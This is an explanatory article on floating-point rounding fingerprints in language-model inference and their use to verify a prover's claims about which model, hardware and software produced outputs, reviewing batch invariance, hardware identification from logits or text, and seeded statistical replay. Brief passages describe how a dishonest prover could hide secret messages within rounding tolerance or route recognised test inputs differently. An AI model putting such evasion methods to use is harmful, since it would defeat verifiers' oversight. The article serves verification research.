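# Floating-point fingerprints as evidence that a neural-network computation was performed

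## How floating-point arithmetic leaves a fingerprint

A computer stores most fractions only approximately, and it rounds after almost every addition or multiplication. A neural network performs billions of these operations for each word it produces. The accumulated errors depend on the chip, the software and the order of the additions. Two different machines running the same network on the same input can therefore produce numbers that differ in their last digits, while one machine repeating the computation under the same conditions usually reproduces every digit. A floating-point fingerprint is this pattern of rounding errors, used as evidence of how someone produced a result.

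Such evidence matters when a verifier wants to check a declaration by a prover it does not trust. The prover, a company or a state, declares that model M turned input x into output y on certain machines. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, considers rival states that have agreed to restrain AI development, and a prover that complies only where cheating would probably be detected. The verifier could replay the computation by running M on x again and comparing the results, or could ask for a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic proof that y is correct which reveals nothing else about the inputs. If rounding makes even an honest replay differ slightly, the verifier has to tolerate small discrepancies, and a dishonest prover can hide altered software or secret messages within that tolerance.

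The prover's declaration contains three claims. The output claim is that y is what M gives for x. The setup claim is that a named combination of chips, software and settings produced y. The exclusivity claim is that nothing else ran on the machines in the meantime. These claims need different evidence. A replay on a different kind of chip may support the output claim to within a tolerance but provide very little evidence about the setup. Even a replay that matches in every bit does not establish exclusivity, because a machine with spare time could have run a second job afterwards without affecting y.

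### Rounding and the order of addition

A floating-point number is a kind of scientific notation in base two: a fixed number of significant digits multiplied by a power of two. In the common 32-bit format, as Khattak and Mikaitis (2025), in *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*, list it, there are 24 significant binary digits. The format can hold every whole number up to 2²⁴, which is 16,777,216. Just above that it can hold only the even ones. Adding 1 to 2²⁴ gives 16,777,217, which lies exactly halfway between two numbers that the format can hold, and the usual rule for ties sends it back down to 2²⁴. So the 1 vanishes, or survives, depending on when the computer adds it:

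(2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ = 0

(2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 = 1

Floating-point addition is not associative, which means that grouping the terms differently can change the sum. This happens because each intermediate result is rounded to a fixed number of significant digits. Shorter formats lose digits sooner. For example, bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, has 8 significant binary digits, so 256 + 1 rounds to 256.

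In September 2025 Horace He gave a more extreme case in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. He added eight numbers whose exact sum is zero in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different answers, all of them tiny. The effect is also small with ordinary data. In *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications*, Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues shuffled lists of a million 64-bit numbers and found that the sums changed by less than 10⁻¹². Adding the same numbers in the same order on the same circuit gives the same error every time, so a verifier needs to know what determines the order.

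### One matrix multiplication on a GPU

Most of the arithmetic in a language model is matrix multiplication. Each number in the resulting matrix is a sum of products, often several thousand of them. A GPU, the type of chip that runs most neural networks, splits that sum into smaller sums at several levels.

The top level is the choice of kernel, the small program that carries out one operation on the GPU. PyTorch, a widely used framework for neural networks, normally calls NVIDIA's matrix library, cuBLAS. The library contains many kernels for the same multiplication, and Cankaya explains that it chooses one based on the shapes of the matrices, the number format and its own version. A software update can therefore change the rounding even when the model and the chip stay the same. Users have reported this, for example in an NVIDIA developer forum thread titled *cublasSgemm produces non-trivially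 different results in CUDA 9.1 vs CUDA 8.0*.

The kernel then divides the result into rectangular tiles and assigns each tile to one of the GPU's cores. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, a result of 1,024 by 1,024 numbers divided into tiles of 128 by 128 gives 64 tiles. The larger version of NVIDIA's H100 data-centre GPU has 132 active cores, so more than half of them would be idle. To use more cores, a kernel can split each sum so that several cores each add up a share of the products, then combine the partial totals. This method, called split-K, is faster for small matrices, and it changes the reduction order, which is the order in which the kernel adds the numbers.

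Within a tile, tensor cores multiply small blocks of matrices and add up the products. The hardware fixes the order of addition within each tensor-core instruction, and software can choose only the order of the groups. The tensor core of the V100, from 2017, adds four products at a time to the running total, while that of the later A100 adds eight and rounds once for the whole group. A sum of 4,096 products is therefore added in 1,024 groups on the V100 and 512 on the A100. Tensor cores do not follow IEEE 754, the general standard for floating-point arithmetic, because repeating its normalisation and rounding steps at every operation would be inefficient. NVIDIA does not publish the details of their arithmetic, so researchers have had to work them out by experiment. *An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication* (2025) quotes the company's instruction manual, which leaves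 accumulation order and rounding "unspecified".

A tensor core typically keeps its running total in 32 bits, and the kernel then rounds the result to bfloat16 for storage. This rounding removes many small discrepancies. But when two totals fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary, it turns a difference in the last place of a 32-bit number into one in the last place of a bfloat16 number, which is 65,536 times as large.

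Besides sums, language models need exponentials, reciprocals and square roots, which NVIDIA GPUs approximate using special circuits that rely on lookup tables. Cankaya found that the same input always gives the same result, but that the result can differ from the correctly rounded value by up to two units in the last place. Many models also use sines and cosines to encode the position of a word. Software libraries compute these, and the libraries differ between GPU and CPU and sometimes between versions.

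### Why other users' requests change the numbers

A language-model server handles a request in two phases. Prefill reads the whole prompt in one pass, and decode then produces the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, reusing stored intermediate results for the earlier tokens at each step. Decoding for a single user would leave most of the GPU idle, so the server processes many requests together in a batch, which grows and shrinks from step to step as requests arrive and finish.

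The batch size, or number of requests in the batch, is also one of the matrix dimensions, and it affects the reduction order by influencing which kernel is chosen. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) illustrates this with a row of four numbers added on a GPU with two cores. If the row is alone in the batch, the cores share it and compute (a + b) + (c + d). If there are four rows, there is enough work for each core to take whole rows, and the same row is added as ((a + b) + c) + d. With a = 2²⁴, b = c = 1 and d = −2²⁴, the result is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, while the exact sum is 2.

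Only the size of the batch matters here, not what the other users wrote. Mathematically, each row of the product is independent of the rest, and batch size affects the result only by changing how the GPU divides the work. Thinking Machines Lab demonstrated the effect on a real GPU. Multiplying one row by a matrix on its own, and then as the first of 2,048 rows, gave results that differed by as much as 1,669.25. The example is artificial, since each result is a sum of 4,096 products with magnitudes of up to a million that almost cancel out, but the script produces the same discrepancy every time it runs on the same setup.

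Attention, the operation through which a model relates each token to earlier ones, adds a complication because its sums run over the tokens in the text. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that a GPU may group 150 tokens differently if it reads all of them in prefill than if it reads 100 and then generates 50. The server's caching and scheduling decisions can change the numbers in the same way.

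### Differences that repeat and differences that do not

All the variation described so far depends on the setup and repeats exactly when the setup does. With atomic addition, the same program can give a different result on each run, even on the same chip with the same input, because many parallel threads add their numbers to one memory cell in whatever order they arrive. The hardware guarantees that no number gets lost, but not the order, which depends on memory delays, clock speed and even temperature.

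In a 2024 experiment, Shanmugavelu and colleagues trained a small neural network 1,000 times on the same data from the same starting point, with only one operation that relied on atomic addition. They got 1,000 different sets of weights, although all the networks performed about equally well. How much avoiding atomic addition slows a computation depends on the operation and the hardware. For a plain sum, the repeatable method closest in speed to the atomic one took 0.2% longer on a V100 and 4.5% longer on a newer GH200, and on an AMD chip a repeatable method was the fastest of all. But for an operation that adds rows of a table at given positions, the repeatable version took 161 microseconds on an H100, compared with about 13 for the atomic version.

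Thinking Machines Lab disputes many engineers' view that this sort of race between threads is why language models give varying answers. A forward pass, the computation from input to output that produces each token, typically contains no atomic additions, and a large matrix multiplication that Horace He ran 1,000 times on a GPU gave identical bits each time. Cankaya did find atomic operations in certain kernels for models with quantized weights, which are stored in fewer bits. In training, some fast kernels for the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights, also use them.

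NVIDIA's documentation makes roughly the same distinction. According to a passage that a user quotes in the forum thread on cuBLAS, the library gives the same bits at every run on GPUs with the same architecture and number of cores, but not necessarily after an upgrade. Another NVIDIA manual warns that a different chip architecture, thread count or memory layout may change the bits. This is encouraging for a verifier, because dependence on the setup makes a fingerprint possible, whereas atomic addition blurs it. However, NVIDIA also offers a summation routine that sorts numbers into fixed ranges of size before adding them. It returns identical results on different GPUs, so the sum doesn't show which GPU produced it.

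### One thousand identical requests

Even if a server's forward pass repeats exactly, users who ask the same question twice can get different answers, partly by design. A model gives every possible next token a score, called its logit, and the software normally draws the next token at random according to those scores. At temperature zero, the software always takes the token with the highest score. Thinking Machines Lab used that setting to ask Qwen3-235B, a large model with openly available weights, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, with 1,000 tokens for each answer. The model still produced 80 distinct answers, and the most frequent occurred 78 times.

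All 1,000 answers had the same first 102 tokens, up to the date of Feynman's birth. At the 103rd token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Horace He's explanation is that changes in server load changed the batch size, which changed the rounding. Such changes usually make no visible difference, but when two candidate tokens have nearly equal scores, a change in the last digits can swap their order, and the model then continues a different text. After he replaced the kernels with batch-invariant ones, which give the same result for a request whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. He tested only one prompt and one model, but replacing the suspected cause and seeing the variation disappear is much stronger evidence than a correlation with server load would have been.

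Later measurements show the same pattern on a larger scale. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then again under normal batching. The first few hundred tokens commonly matched, but after the first mismatch most pairs of answers shared almost no further stretches of text. Xin and colleagues gave one model 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of load. The wording changed on 790 of them and the final answer on only 33. Text is therefore a coarse way to detect a fingerprint, since the underlying numbers can differ for hundreds of tokens before any word does. Xin and colleagues compared the bits of the token probabilities instead in their own tests of invariance.

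### Fixing the order, and the price

A batch-invariant kernel keeps one reduction order for all batch sizes. It must therefore either avoid splitting the reduction, which slows down small batches, or split it at every batch size, which slows down large ones. Thinking Machines Lab reported about 20% lower performance in matrix multiplication than with cuBLAS. Generating 1,000 short answers with a smaller model on vLLM, a popular serving program, took 26 seconds by default and 55 seconds with the new kernels. Some work on the attention kernel reduced the latter to 42 seconds. The lab described the code as largely unoptimised.

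Gond and colleagues, at Microsoft Research and the University of Washington, measured a larger slowdown, with the same matrix kernels reaching a peak speed 63% below that of cuBLAS. They also found that SGLang, another serving program, switched a whole batch to the slow kernels even when only one of eleven requests needed a repeatable answer, which cut output from 931 tokens per second to 415.

In the alternative, LLM-42, the server generates tokens with ordinary fast kernels and holds them back from the user. At intervals it replays a window of recent tokens, typically 32 to 64, in a pass that always has the same shape. Most ordinary kernels give a request the same numbers at any position in the batch, as long as the batch's shape is constant. The method relies on this property, which is weaker than batch invariance. The server releases the tokens that agree with the replay. At the first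 disagreement, it keeps the replay's token, discards the rest of the window and continues from there. It also overwrites the stored intermediate results with those from the replay, because tokens can agree even when the underlying numbers differ.

More than half of the requests needed no correction, and in the worst offline test the server recomputed 11% of the tokens. With one request in eleven marked as repeatable, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second. In the prototype, each check briefly halts all other requests, and the server cannot reuse stored results from earlier turns of a conversation. The check runs on the prover's own server, so by itself it proves nothing to a verifier, but it does give the verifier a well-defined computation to replay.

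Two other systems fix the batch shape in advance. Zhao and colleagues run each prefill alone and pad every decode step with dummy requests up to a constant size. A decode step took 32.6 milliseconds with this padding, compared with 88.4 with batch-invariant kernels and 19.4 with neither. *BlockLock* (2026) reports an overhead of 5.4–6.9% for a similar method, in tests with batches of only four requests.

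Xin and colleagues reduce the slowdown caused by enforcing batch invariance. Many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, but the rules that select among them depend on the batch. Their system, Detent, finds the few values in those rules that vary with the batch and fixes them in advance. Time per token rose to between 1.04 and 1.17 times that of the standard settings, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the built-in deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang. These figures apply to traffic similar to that used for tuning. With the wrong tuning, one workload took more than four times as long as it needed to. In a comparison with their own port of LLM-42, Detent had lower delay at every request rate, though LLM-42 was up to 2.6% faster at processing long documents in bulk when few requests had to be repeatable. These results suggest that repeatable inference no longer has to be slow, at least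 for an operator willing to tune for it.

None of these methods removes the fingerprint entirely. The guarantee from Zhao and colleagues, for example, applies only to one kind of hardware, one set of kernel versions and one number format, so the outputs still depend on the chip and the software. The methods do remove the trace of the batch size, which may make the exclusivity claim harder to check. Cankaya notes that with ordinary kernels, a prover needs to log only one additional integer per forward pass, the batch size, for a verifier to reproduce the rounding. If the prover adds unreported requests to a batch, the rounding will often change and the replay will fail. Batch-invariant kernels make the log entry unnecessary, but their outputs are the same with or without the extra requests. Cankaya therefore suggests that a prover might choose, or have to accept, kernels whose outputs vary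 with whatever the verifier needs to check.

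## Identifying hardware and software from a model's outputs

A verifier can use rounding to check the setup claim only if different setups produce differences the verifier can see. Researchers have measured how often they do with a harder task, in which an observer sees only a model's outputs and tries to identify the hardware and software that produced them. The observer saw every digit of the output in the earliest experiments, but only the text of a chatbot's replies in the latest, from May 2026.

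### Image classifiers on nine computers

Schlögl, Kupek and Böhme (2021), in *Forensicability of Deep Neural Network Inference Pipelines*, borrowed their approach from photo forensics, where analysts identify a camera by the characteristic noise that its processing leaves in each picture. They studied image classifiers, networks that assign a picture to one of several categories. They assume an analyst who knows the trained network and the input picture, and who sees the network's confidence in each category as a real number.

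Researchers ran three classifiers on the CPUs (general-purpose processors) of nine computers, three in their own lab and six rented from Google and Amazon. All nine used the same version of TensorFlow, a neural-network framework, and the researchers compared the outputs bit by bit. For the simplest classifier, which reads handwritten digits, the nine computers produced four different outputs. For each of the other two, both much deeper networks, they produced six. Each computer reproduced its own output exactly on every repeat.

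Setups that produce identical numbers form an equivalence class, and no analysis of those numbers can tell them apart. Two computers with Intel Skylake chips, one from Google and one from Amazon, were in the same class in all three tests. An AMD chip and an Intel Broadwell chip shared a class for the digit classifier but not for the deeper networks, so a class depends on both the computation and the hardware. The method also gave hints about hardware that the cloud companies had not fully described. Amazon listed one computer only as an Intel Xeon, and its outputs matched those of Google's Broadwell computer every time. Another Amazon computer, listed as a Broadwell, matched no other computer on the deeper networks. Customers could specify only a minimum chip generation, so Amazon may have supplied a newer chip.

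The researchers also tested where the differences came from. Before running a network, TensorFlow prepares an execution plan, which sets out the operations and adapts them to the processor. Using a version of TensorFlow for mobile devices, the researchers prepared a plan on each of their three lab computers and then ran every plan on every computer. Each plan produced identical results on all three, but plans from different computers could produce different results even when run on the same computer. In this test, the fingerprint came from the computer that prepared the plan, whereas a setup claim is about the computer that did the arithmetic. On a GPU, the tensor cores fix part of the order of operations, so copying a plan should not copy the whole fingerprint.

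Whether outputs differed between computers also depended on the network's architecture. When Schlögl and colleagues removed the convolutions from the digit classifier, all nine computers gave the same output. A convolution slides a small grid of weights across a picture and adds up the products at each position, so it involves many long sums. An untrained network with one convolutional layer still gave identical outputs across computers, but one with two layers did not.

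Many services return only the chosen category, which almost always hides the tiny differences in confidence between computers. To expose them, the researchers constructed "boundary samples", pictures for which the two leading categories are almost exactly tied. They started from an ordinary picture and repeatedly changed its pixels to make the current category less likely, reversing direction whenever the label flipped and taking smaller steps as the two confidences converged. An Intel computer labeled one of the resulting pictures a 9, with a confidence of 0.49980018 against 0.49979922 for the runner-up, while the AMD computer labeled it a 4. The researchers tested 100 such pictures for each network. Labels differed between computers for 48% of the digit classifier's pictures, but for only 12% and 3% of the deeper networks' pictures.

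In the follow-up paper *iNNformant*, Schlögl, Kupek and Böhme (2021) improved the search by using all the candidate processors during the final steps. They had four groups of processors, one from AMD and three from Intel, and looked for pictures that one group would label differently from all the others. Starting from 400 test pictures for each network, the search succeeded for 70.5% of the clothing pictures and 28.25% of the more complex colour photographs. In one case, the two oldest Intel generations labelled a picture a coat and all the other processors labelled it a shirt. A small set of such pictures can identify any of the four groups from labels alone.

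### The causes of deviation on 75 platforms

Two years later, *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks* (Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme, 2023) repeated the comparison on 75 platforms, each a combination of processor type, number of cores and memory size. For a single network and input, these platforms produced up to 26 different outputs. The 64 platforms without GPUs formed between 3 and 16 equivalence classes, depending on the network. The 11 with GPUs formed between 8 and 10, and each of those classes contained a single GPU.

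On CPUs, the researchers traced the differences to parallel processing within each core and across cores. Modern CPUs have instructions that apply one operation to several numbers at once, and newer generations can handle larger groups, up to 512 bits at a time. The group size affects the order of addition. Among computers with two cores, the equivalence classes matched the group sizes each chip supported. With more cores, each core received a smaller share of the work, until the share was too small for the widest instructions. At four cores, Intel's Ice Lake chips gave the same numbers as the older Skylake ones. From 16 cores upwards, every Intel generation after Ivy Bridge gave the same numbers, which reduced the five classes found at two cores to three. A verifier that established its reference classes on machines with few cores would therefore overestimate how well it could distinguish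 machines with many cores.

The main cause of differing outputs on GPUs was the choice of convolution algorithm. Several algorithms can compute a convolution, and they round differently. Just before the first run, TensorFlow times each available algorithm once on random data and picks the fastest, so brief congestion inside the computer can change which one it picks. In 33 sessions with the same network and input, an NVIDIA P100 used six different sequences of algorithms and produced four different outputs. Installing the same GPU in a different host computer could also change the sequence. Of the 99 GPU outputs in the study, 39 did not repeat.

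Choosing the fastest algorithm can make outputs vary between runs, as atomic addition can, but the remedy is different. Once the researchers controlled for the choice of algorithm and the other causes of variation they had found, all outputs repeated exactly. A prover could therefore record which algorithm each layer used, and a verifier could use the same ones. TensorFlow also has a setting that selects the first available algorithm instead of the fastest. Different GPUs support different algorithms, so their outputs can differ even with this setting.

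Schlögl and colleagues also tested whether the data affected the equivalence classes. For one layer, they tried twelve combinations of weights and inputs, some from the trained network and others random, and got identical classes each time. The number format did affect the classes. 14 CPU platforms formed nine classes with 32-bit numbers, four with 64-bit and three with 16-bit. Longer formats lose less in each rounding, and shorter ones round many small discrepancies away. The classes that remained at 16 bits followed no clear pattern, since computers with the same AMD processor type appeared in all three, depending on their number of cores.

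### Which GPU runs a language model

A company that sells access to a language model might advertise an H100 but run a quantized version of the model on a cheaper chip. In *Hardware and Software Platform Inference*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) asked whether a customer could detect this. In their main scenario, the customer knows the model and receives logits or token probabilities along with the text. The customer can also rent each candidate setup and run the same model on it to collect reference outputs.

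One of their two methods uses border inputs, which are the boundary samples of the earlier studies with a new search procedure. Suppose that a classifier gives outputs F(X) and F′(X) for the picture X on two setups, and that y and y′ are the categories it chooses. The procedure adjusts X to increase

L = C(F(X), y′) + C(F′(X), y)

where C, the cross-entropy, is larger the less probability an output gives to the stated category. While both setups choose the same category, increasing L makes both less confident in it and moves the picture towards a boundary. Because of the difference in rounding, one label flips slightly before the other. From then on, increasing L drives the two outputs further apart.

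For image classifiers, border inputs always distinguished between number formats on the same GPU. They also distinguished a Quadro RTX 8000 from an H100 in five of seven formats with one picture per batch. In the other two, both 8-bit floating-point formats, they did so with 32 pictures per batch. Border inputs worked poorly for language models because a prompt consists of whole tokens, which the search cannot change by tiny amounts, and because the calculation needs a lot of GPU memory.

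The other method examines the distribution of logits and needs no search. The customer asks the model for a list of random words. Many continuations are about equally suitable, so the highest logits lie close together. In the version published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, Zhang and colleagues took the 256 highest logits for each generated token and split each number into its sign, exponent and fraction. They then trained a support-vector machine, a standard statistical classifier, to recognise the setups from these bit patterns. The method needed 256 requests for each setup, or around 60,000 tokens. At their assumed price of less than $0.05 per thousand tokens, the reference data for one setup would cost under $3.

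With Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with openly available weights, the classifier distinguished an A100 from an RTX A6000 with 100% accuracy. In a harder test, it chose among 18 setups combining three GPUs (A100, A6000 and L40S), two 16-bit number formats and three implementations of attention. It was right 83.9% of the time, compared with 5.6% for random guessing. These are the highest and lowest accuracies the paper reports for distinguishing GPUs when the observer has access to the model.

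The classifier made no mistakes on the nine setups that used bfloat16, so the errors behind the 83.9% average all came from the nine that used FP16, a 16-bit format with 11 significant binary digits instead of 8. Its accuracy on those nine was between 64% and 74%, and every error confused one FP16 setup with another. A likely reason is that bfloat16 rounds more coarsely. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) found that changing the batch size made the probability of the leading token fluctuate 4 to 12 times as much in bfloat16 as in FP16. A language model performs so many operations that some discrepancies are almost certain to survive the coarser rounding, which then enlarges them, so this result need not conflict with the finding that 16-bit numbers reduced the number of classes on CPUs.

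To test conditions closer to commercial use, Zhang and colleagues then installed the serving program SGLang on rented machines and sent requests through a standard programming interface. The classifier picked the correct setup out of 16 in 99.1% of cases. Accuracy was 98.5% when it only had to tell whether the GPU was an A40 or an L40, regardless of software, and 97.3% for a 70-billion-parameter model on four systems, each tested in both 16-bit formats. The last figure is weaker evidence that the classifier can identify chips, because it may have recognised how each system divided the model among its GPUs. The AMD system had two GPUs and the H100 system had four. Only the L40 and A40 systems, with eight each, divided the model the same way.

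Zhang and colleagues report 100% accuracy in distinguishing an A100 from two older GPUs by the outputs of image classifiers, but they tested the classifier that identifies the GPU on the same pictures they had used to train it. The figure therefore shows that the reference outputs are distinguishable, but it doesn't measure how well the method would work on other inputs. They justify reusing the pictures by pointing out that an observer could do the same, since it chooses the pictures.

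Some setups could not be distinguished. The Quadro RTX 8000, a workstation card, and the GeForce RTX 2080 Ti, a gaming card, gave identical logits in every test, so they belong to one equivalence class for those computations. NVIDIA assigns both to the same hardware generation (compute capability 7.5), and they have similar numbers of tensor cores. Border inputs failed because the two cards' decision boundaries coincide, which leaves no picture between them, and the classifier failed because there were no differences to learn from. Changing the version of NVIDIA's CUDA software also made no difference for an image classifier on the RTX 8000, although users have seen an update change results for other operations. Splitting a class requires a computation for which the setups differ, such as one using another model or number format. Changing the batch size can also help, but outputs at different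 batch sizes differ so much that the observer needs separate reference data for each common size.

In the other scenario, the customer does not know the model and trains the classifier on the outputs of other models. The paper summarises these results as up to three times better than random guessing. For language models, accuracy ranged from 22.7% to 60.3%, against 25% by chance, and depended heavily on which models the classifier was trained on. These tests covered only the number format a model used, not the GPU it ran on. The evidence that outputs can identify a GPU therefore comes entirely from tests in which the observer knew the model. This restricts a verifier less than a customer, because a verifier can require the prover to declare the model.

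### Identification from text alone

Chatbots usually show neither logits nor probabilities. In *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models*, Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues (2026) showed that a chatbot's text can be enough to identify the hardware or software running it. Their observer knows the model and its system prompt (the company's standing instructions to it) but sees only the replies. They describe this observer as an attacker who wants to know which serving program a company uses in order to exploit its known security flaws, but they note that a customer could use the same method to check what hardware it is paying for.

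The researchers compared 30 combinations of inference engine (serving program), attention backend (a library of kernels for the attention operation) and GPU. They used four engines, six backends and three NVIDIA GPUs, the H100, A100 and L4. There were only 30 combinations because not every backend works with every engine. They ran three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters on each combination.

Their prompts aim to make different stages of the computation visible in the text:

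- 5,000 yes-or-no questions, which need only one generated token and so mainly reflect the rounding in prefill
- 1,700 passages containing a rare string of characters that the model has to repeat, which reflect small errors during decode
- 150 long texts with a number hidden in them, which the server has to read in several pieces
- 100 requests to repeat a word or sentence 100 times, which make the server reuse stored intermediate results

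One of the yes-or-no questions is whether England lost a game in the 1966 World Cup. The model gave "yes" a probability of 0.3775 on an A100 with SGLang, 0.4999 (the same as "no") on an H100 with SGLang and a different attention backend, and 0.5622 on an H100 with the TensorRT-LLM engine. Rounding errors could produce differences this large. The probabilities correspond to gaps of −0.5, 0 and 0.25 between the "yes" and "no" logits, and bfloat16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. If the logits were about that size, a few rounding steps would account for the change from "no" to "yes".

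For every reply, the observer recorded one number, such as 1 for "yes" and 0 for anything else, or the proportion of the requested repetitions that the model completed. The researchers trained separate random forests, classifiers that combine many decision trees, to recognise the engine, the backend and the GPU from these numbers. Above temperature zero, the observer sent each prompt 50 times and took a majority vote. The table gives the accuracy, averaged over the three models.

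| Component | Temperature 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference engine | 100% | 80% | 76% | 76% | 25% |
| Attention backend | 100% | 71% | 58% | 46% | 17% |
| GPU | 100% | 78% | 59% | 58% | 33% |

At temperature zero, 113 well-chosen prompts could be enough to identify the engine, the backend and the GPU. About ten were enough for the engine, while the backend and the GPU needed close to 100. Wimbauer and colleagues acknowledge that classification without sampling amounts to looking up a known pattern of replies. The perfect score therefore shows that all 30 setups left different patterns in the text, which is remarkable given how rarely rounding changes a word. It does not show that the classifier would work under conditions absent from its training data.

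After training on batches of 32, 64 and 128 requests, the classifier identified the GPU at a batch size of 256 with an accuracy of 97% for one model, 85% for another and 68% for the third. When the training and test temperatures differed, GPU accuracy was lower still, between 34% and 42%, which is hardly better than guessing. Even when the temperatures matched, accuracy depended on the model. At a temperature of 0.9, it was 70% for Qwen2.5-7B and 47% for Llama-3.2-3B. Sampled outputs therefore provide usable evidence of the engine but often only weak evidence of the GPU.

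Wimbauer and colleagues discuss several defences but don't measure any of them. If every company used the same software and hardware, the differences would disappear, but companies could no longer choose a system that suits their budget or workload. Random noise in the weights or inputs could hide the fingerprint, but it would have to flip some otherwise stable answers. That might be acceptable in a casual chatbot but not in a medical one. Limiting the number of prompts per user has little downside, though an attacker could spread its questions over many accounts. Zhang and colleagues suggest flipping random bits in the logits, but they don't test this either. Under a verification agreement, any undeclared noise would itself depart from the declared computation.

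### Choosing from a list and confirming a claim

In all these experiments, the observer chose the most likely setup from a predefined list, and nobody was trying to mislead it. A verifier must instead confirm or reject one declared setup, and the prover may have picked a different one because it is hard to detect.

This kind of classifier can only name setups on its list. If the prover uses an unlisted chip, the classifier names the listed setup with the most similar outputs, which may be the declared one. Wimbauer and colleagues concede that identification may be impossible for proprietary systems, such as those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, without prior knowledge of the system. A verifier would need a test that can also find that no listed setup matches, and an estimate of how often the test rejects honest provers.

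Average accuracy is also a poor guide to how well a method detects deliberate cheating. The weight of a result as evidence for the declared setup, against some particular alternative, is the ratio

P(result | declared setup) / P(result | alternative setup)

An experiment's accuracy is an average over all the setups the researchers included, but a dishonest prover needs only one alternative setup for which this ratio is close to 1. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the ratio was exactly 1 for a prover that declares an RTX 8000 but uses an RTX 2080 Ti, and more requests of the same kind would not have changed it.

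The prover may also recognise the test, since few ordinary users ask for random words hundreds of times or send the same question about the 1966 World Cup 50 times in a row. The *iNNformant* study considers a firm with a licence to run a model only on certain hardware, which could send any obvious test pictures to the licensed machine and everything else to a cheaper one. The study therefore kept the changes to its pictures too small for a person to notice. But it says the pictures probably could not be hidden from someone able to run the model on several types of processor, because the labels would change between those processors too. A prover with a large data centre could probably detect them this way. It might also reproduce the declared setup's rounding on different hardware, in which case even a perfect match would be misleading.

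These studies are difficult largely because an outside customer cannot see the setup that runs the model. A verifier can require the prover to declare the batch size, software versions and temperature, and to record the inputs and outputs of its ordinary requests. The verifier can then select some of those requests afterwards, when the prover can no longer treat them differently, and replay them with the known model on the declared setup. This comparison doesn't need a list of alternatives, but unless the replay is bit-exact, the verifier must decide how large a discrepancy to accept from an honest prover.

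## Comparing outputs statistically with a trusted replay

A verifier that accepts small differences needs a rule for telling rounding from cheating. *DiFR* (short for "divergence from reference"), which Adam Karvonen and colleagues published in November 2025, offers one for language models. The verifier runs the declared model on a setup it trusts and rejects the prover's output if it differs from the replay's prediction by more than an honest setup's output would. Token-DiFR, one of the method's two forms, needs only the generated text from the prover. The other, Activation-DiFR, also uses a short fingerprint of the model's internal activations. Both need the model's weights, so a customer can use them only on openly available models.

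The verifier feeds the prompt and the prover's whole answer through the model in one pass, as in prefill, instead of generating the answer again. This gives the logits at every position, conditioned on the prover's earlier tokens. It takes much less time than decoding and prevents an early mismatch from changing the text that follows. However, prefill and decode can use different reduction orders, even if both parties use identical chips and software.

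### How a shared seed fixes the random choice

Above temperature zero, a token from the wrong model can look like an unlikely draw from the right one. But the randomness comes from a generator that turns a starting number, the seed, into a fixed sequence of numbers that only look random. A verifier with the seed can reproduce the sequence.

The serving program vLLM draws tokens by a method called the Gumbel-Max trick. For each candidate token j, it takes a number u between 0 and 1 from the generator, converts it into noise g = −ln(−ln u), and adds the noise to the token's logit ℓ, scaled by the temperature T:

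s_j = ℓ_j + T·g_j

The sampler chooses the token with the highest total. Over many seeds, it chooses each token in proportion to its probability, but any one seed gives only one choice. *Break Step* (2026) traces the noise through the code of vLLM 0.10.2, where every request with a seed gets its own random number generator. Other users' requests can therefore change the rounding of the logits but not the noise. Two honest machines choose different tokens only when the two highest totals are nearly tied.

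Token-DiFR scores the prover's token c by how far it falls short of the winner in the verifier's replay:

Δ = max_j s_j − s_c

The verifier calculates every s from its own logits and the shared noise. The score is zero if the replay picks the same token. The following example, with invented logits and a temperature of 1, has three candidates for the next word. The prover has secretly quantized the model, which shifts its logits.

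| Token | Verifier's logit | Probability | Noise from seed | Verifier's total | Prover's logit | Prover's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| blue | 20.00 | 57% | −0.19 | 19.81 | 20.30 | 20.11 |
| grey | 19.50 | 35% | 0.67 | 20.17 | 19.40 | 20.07 |
| clear | 18.00 | 8% | 1.50 | 19.50 | 17.90 | 19.40 |

Because of the noise, the replay chooses "grey" although "blue" is more probable. An honest prover whose rounding shifted the logits by a few hundredths would also choose "grey" and score zero. The quantized model chooses "blue", so its score is Δ = 20.17 − 19.81 = 0.36. Without the seed, the verifier would have no reason to object to "blue", the most probable word. Even with the seed, a single score of 0.36 is weak evidence because it is only about three rounding steps in bfloat16.

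Servers often discard improbable tokens before drawing one. In the *DiFR* tests, the server kept at most 50 candidates, then narrowed them to the most probable ones that together made up 95% of the probability. If the verifier's replay discards a token that the prover chose, the score is infinite until a later step caps it.

At temperature zero, the formula has no noise, so the verifier only has to check whether the prover chose the token with the highest logit. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a customer can already do this without the company's cooperation. But a dishonest company could use the correct model only for requests at temperature zero. For verification at other temperatures, the company has to disclose its sampling procedure and accept a seed for each request. A verifier can then check any request in the logs. The customer or the verifier should supply the seed in advance,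 because a prover that could choose it afterwards would be much less constrained.

### Pooling the scores and setting a threshold

Most tokens provide no evidence about the prover's setup, because the model often assigns nearly all the probability to one next token. With Llama-3.1-8B, 76% of tokens matched the replay even when the server used the wrong seed. With the right seed, 92% matched if the server had quantized the weights to 4 bits, compared with 99% for honest setups. The verifier must therefore look for a small excess of non-zero scores over many tokens.

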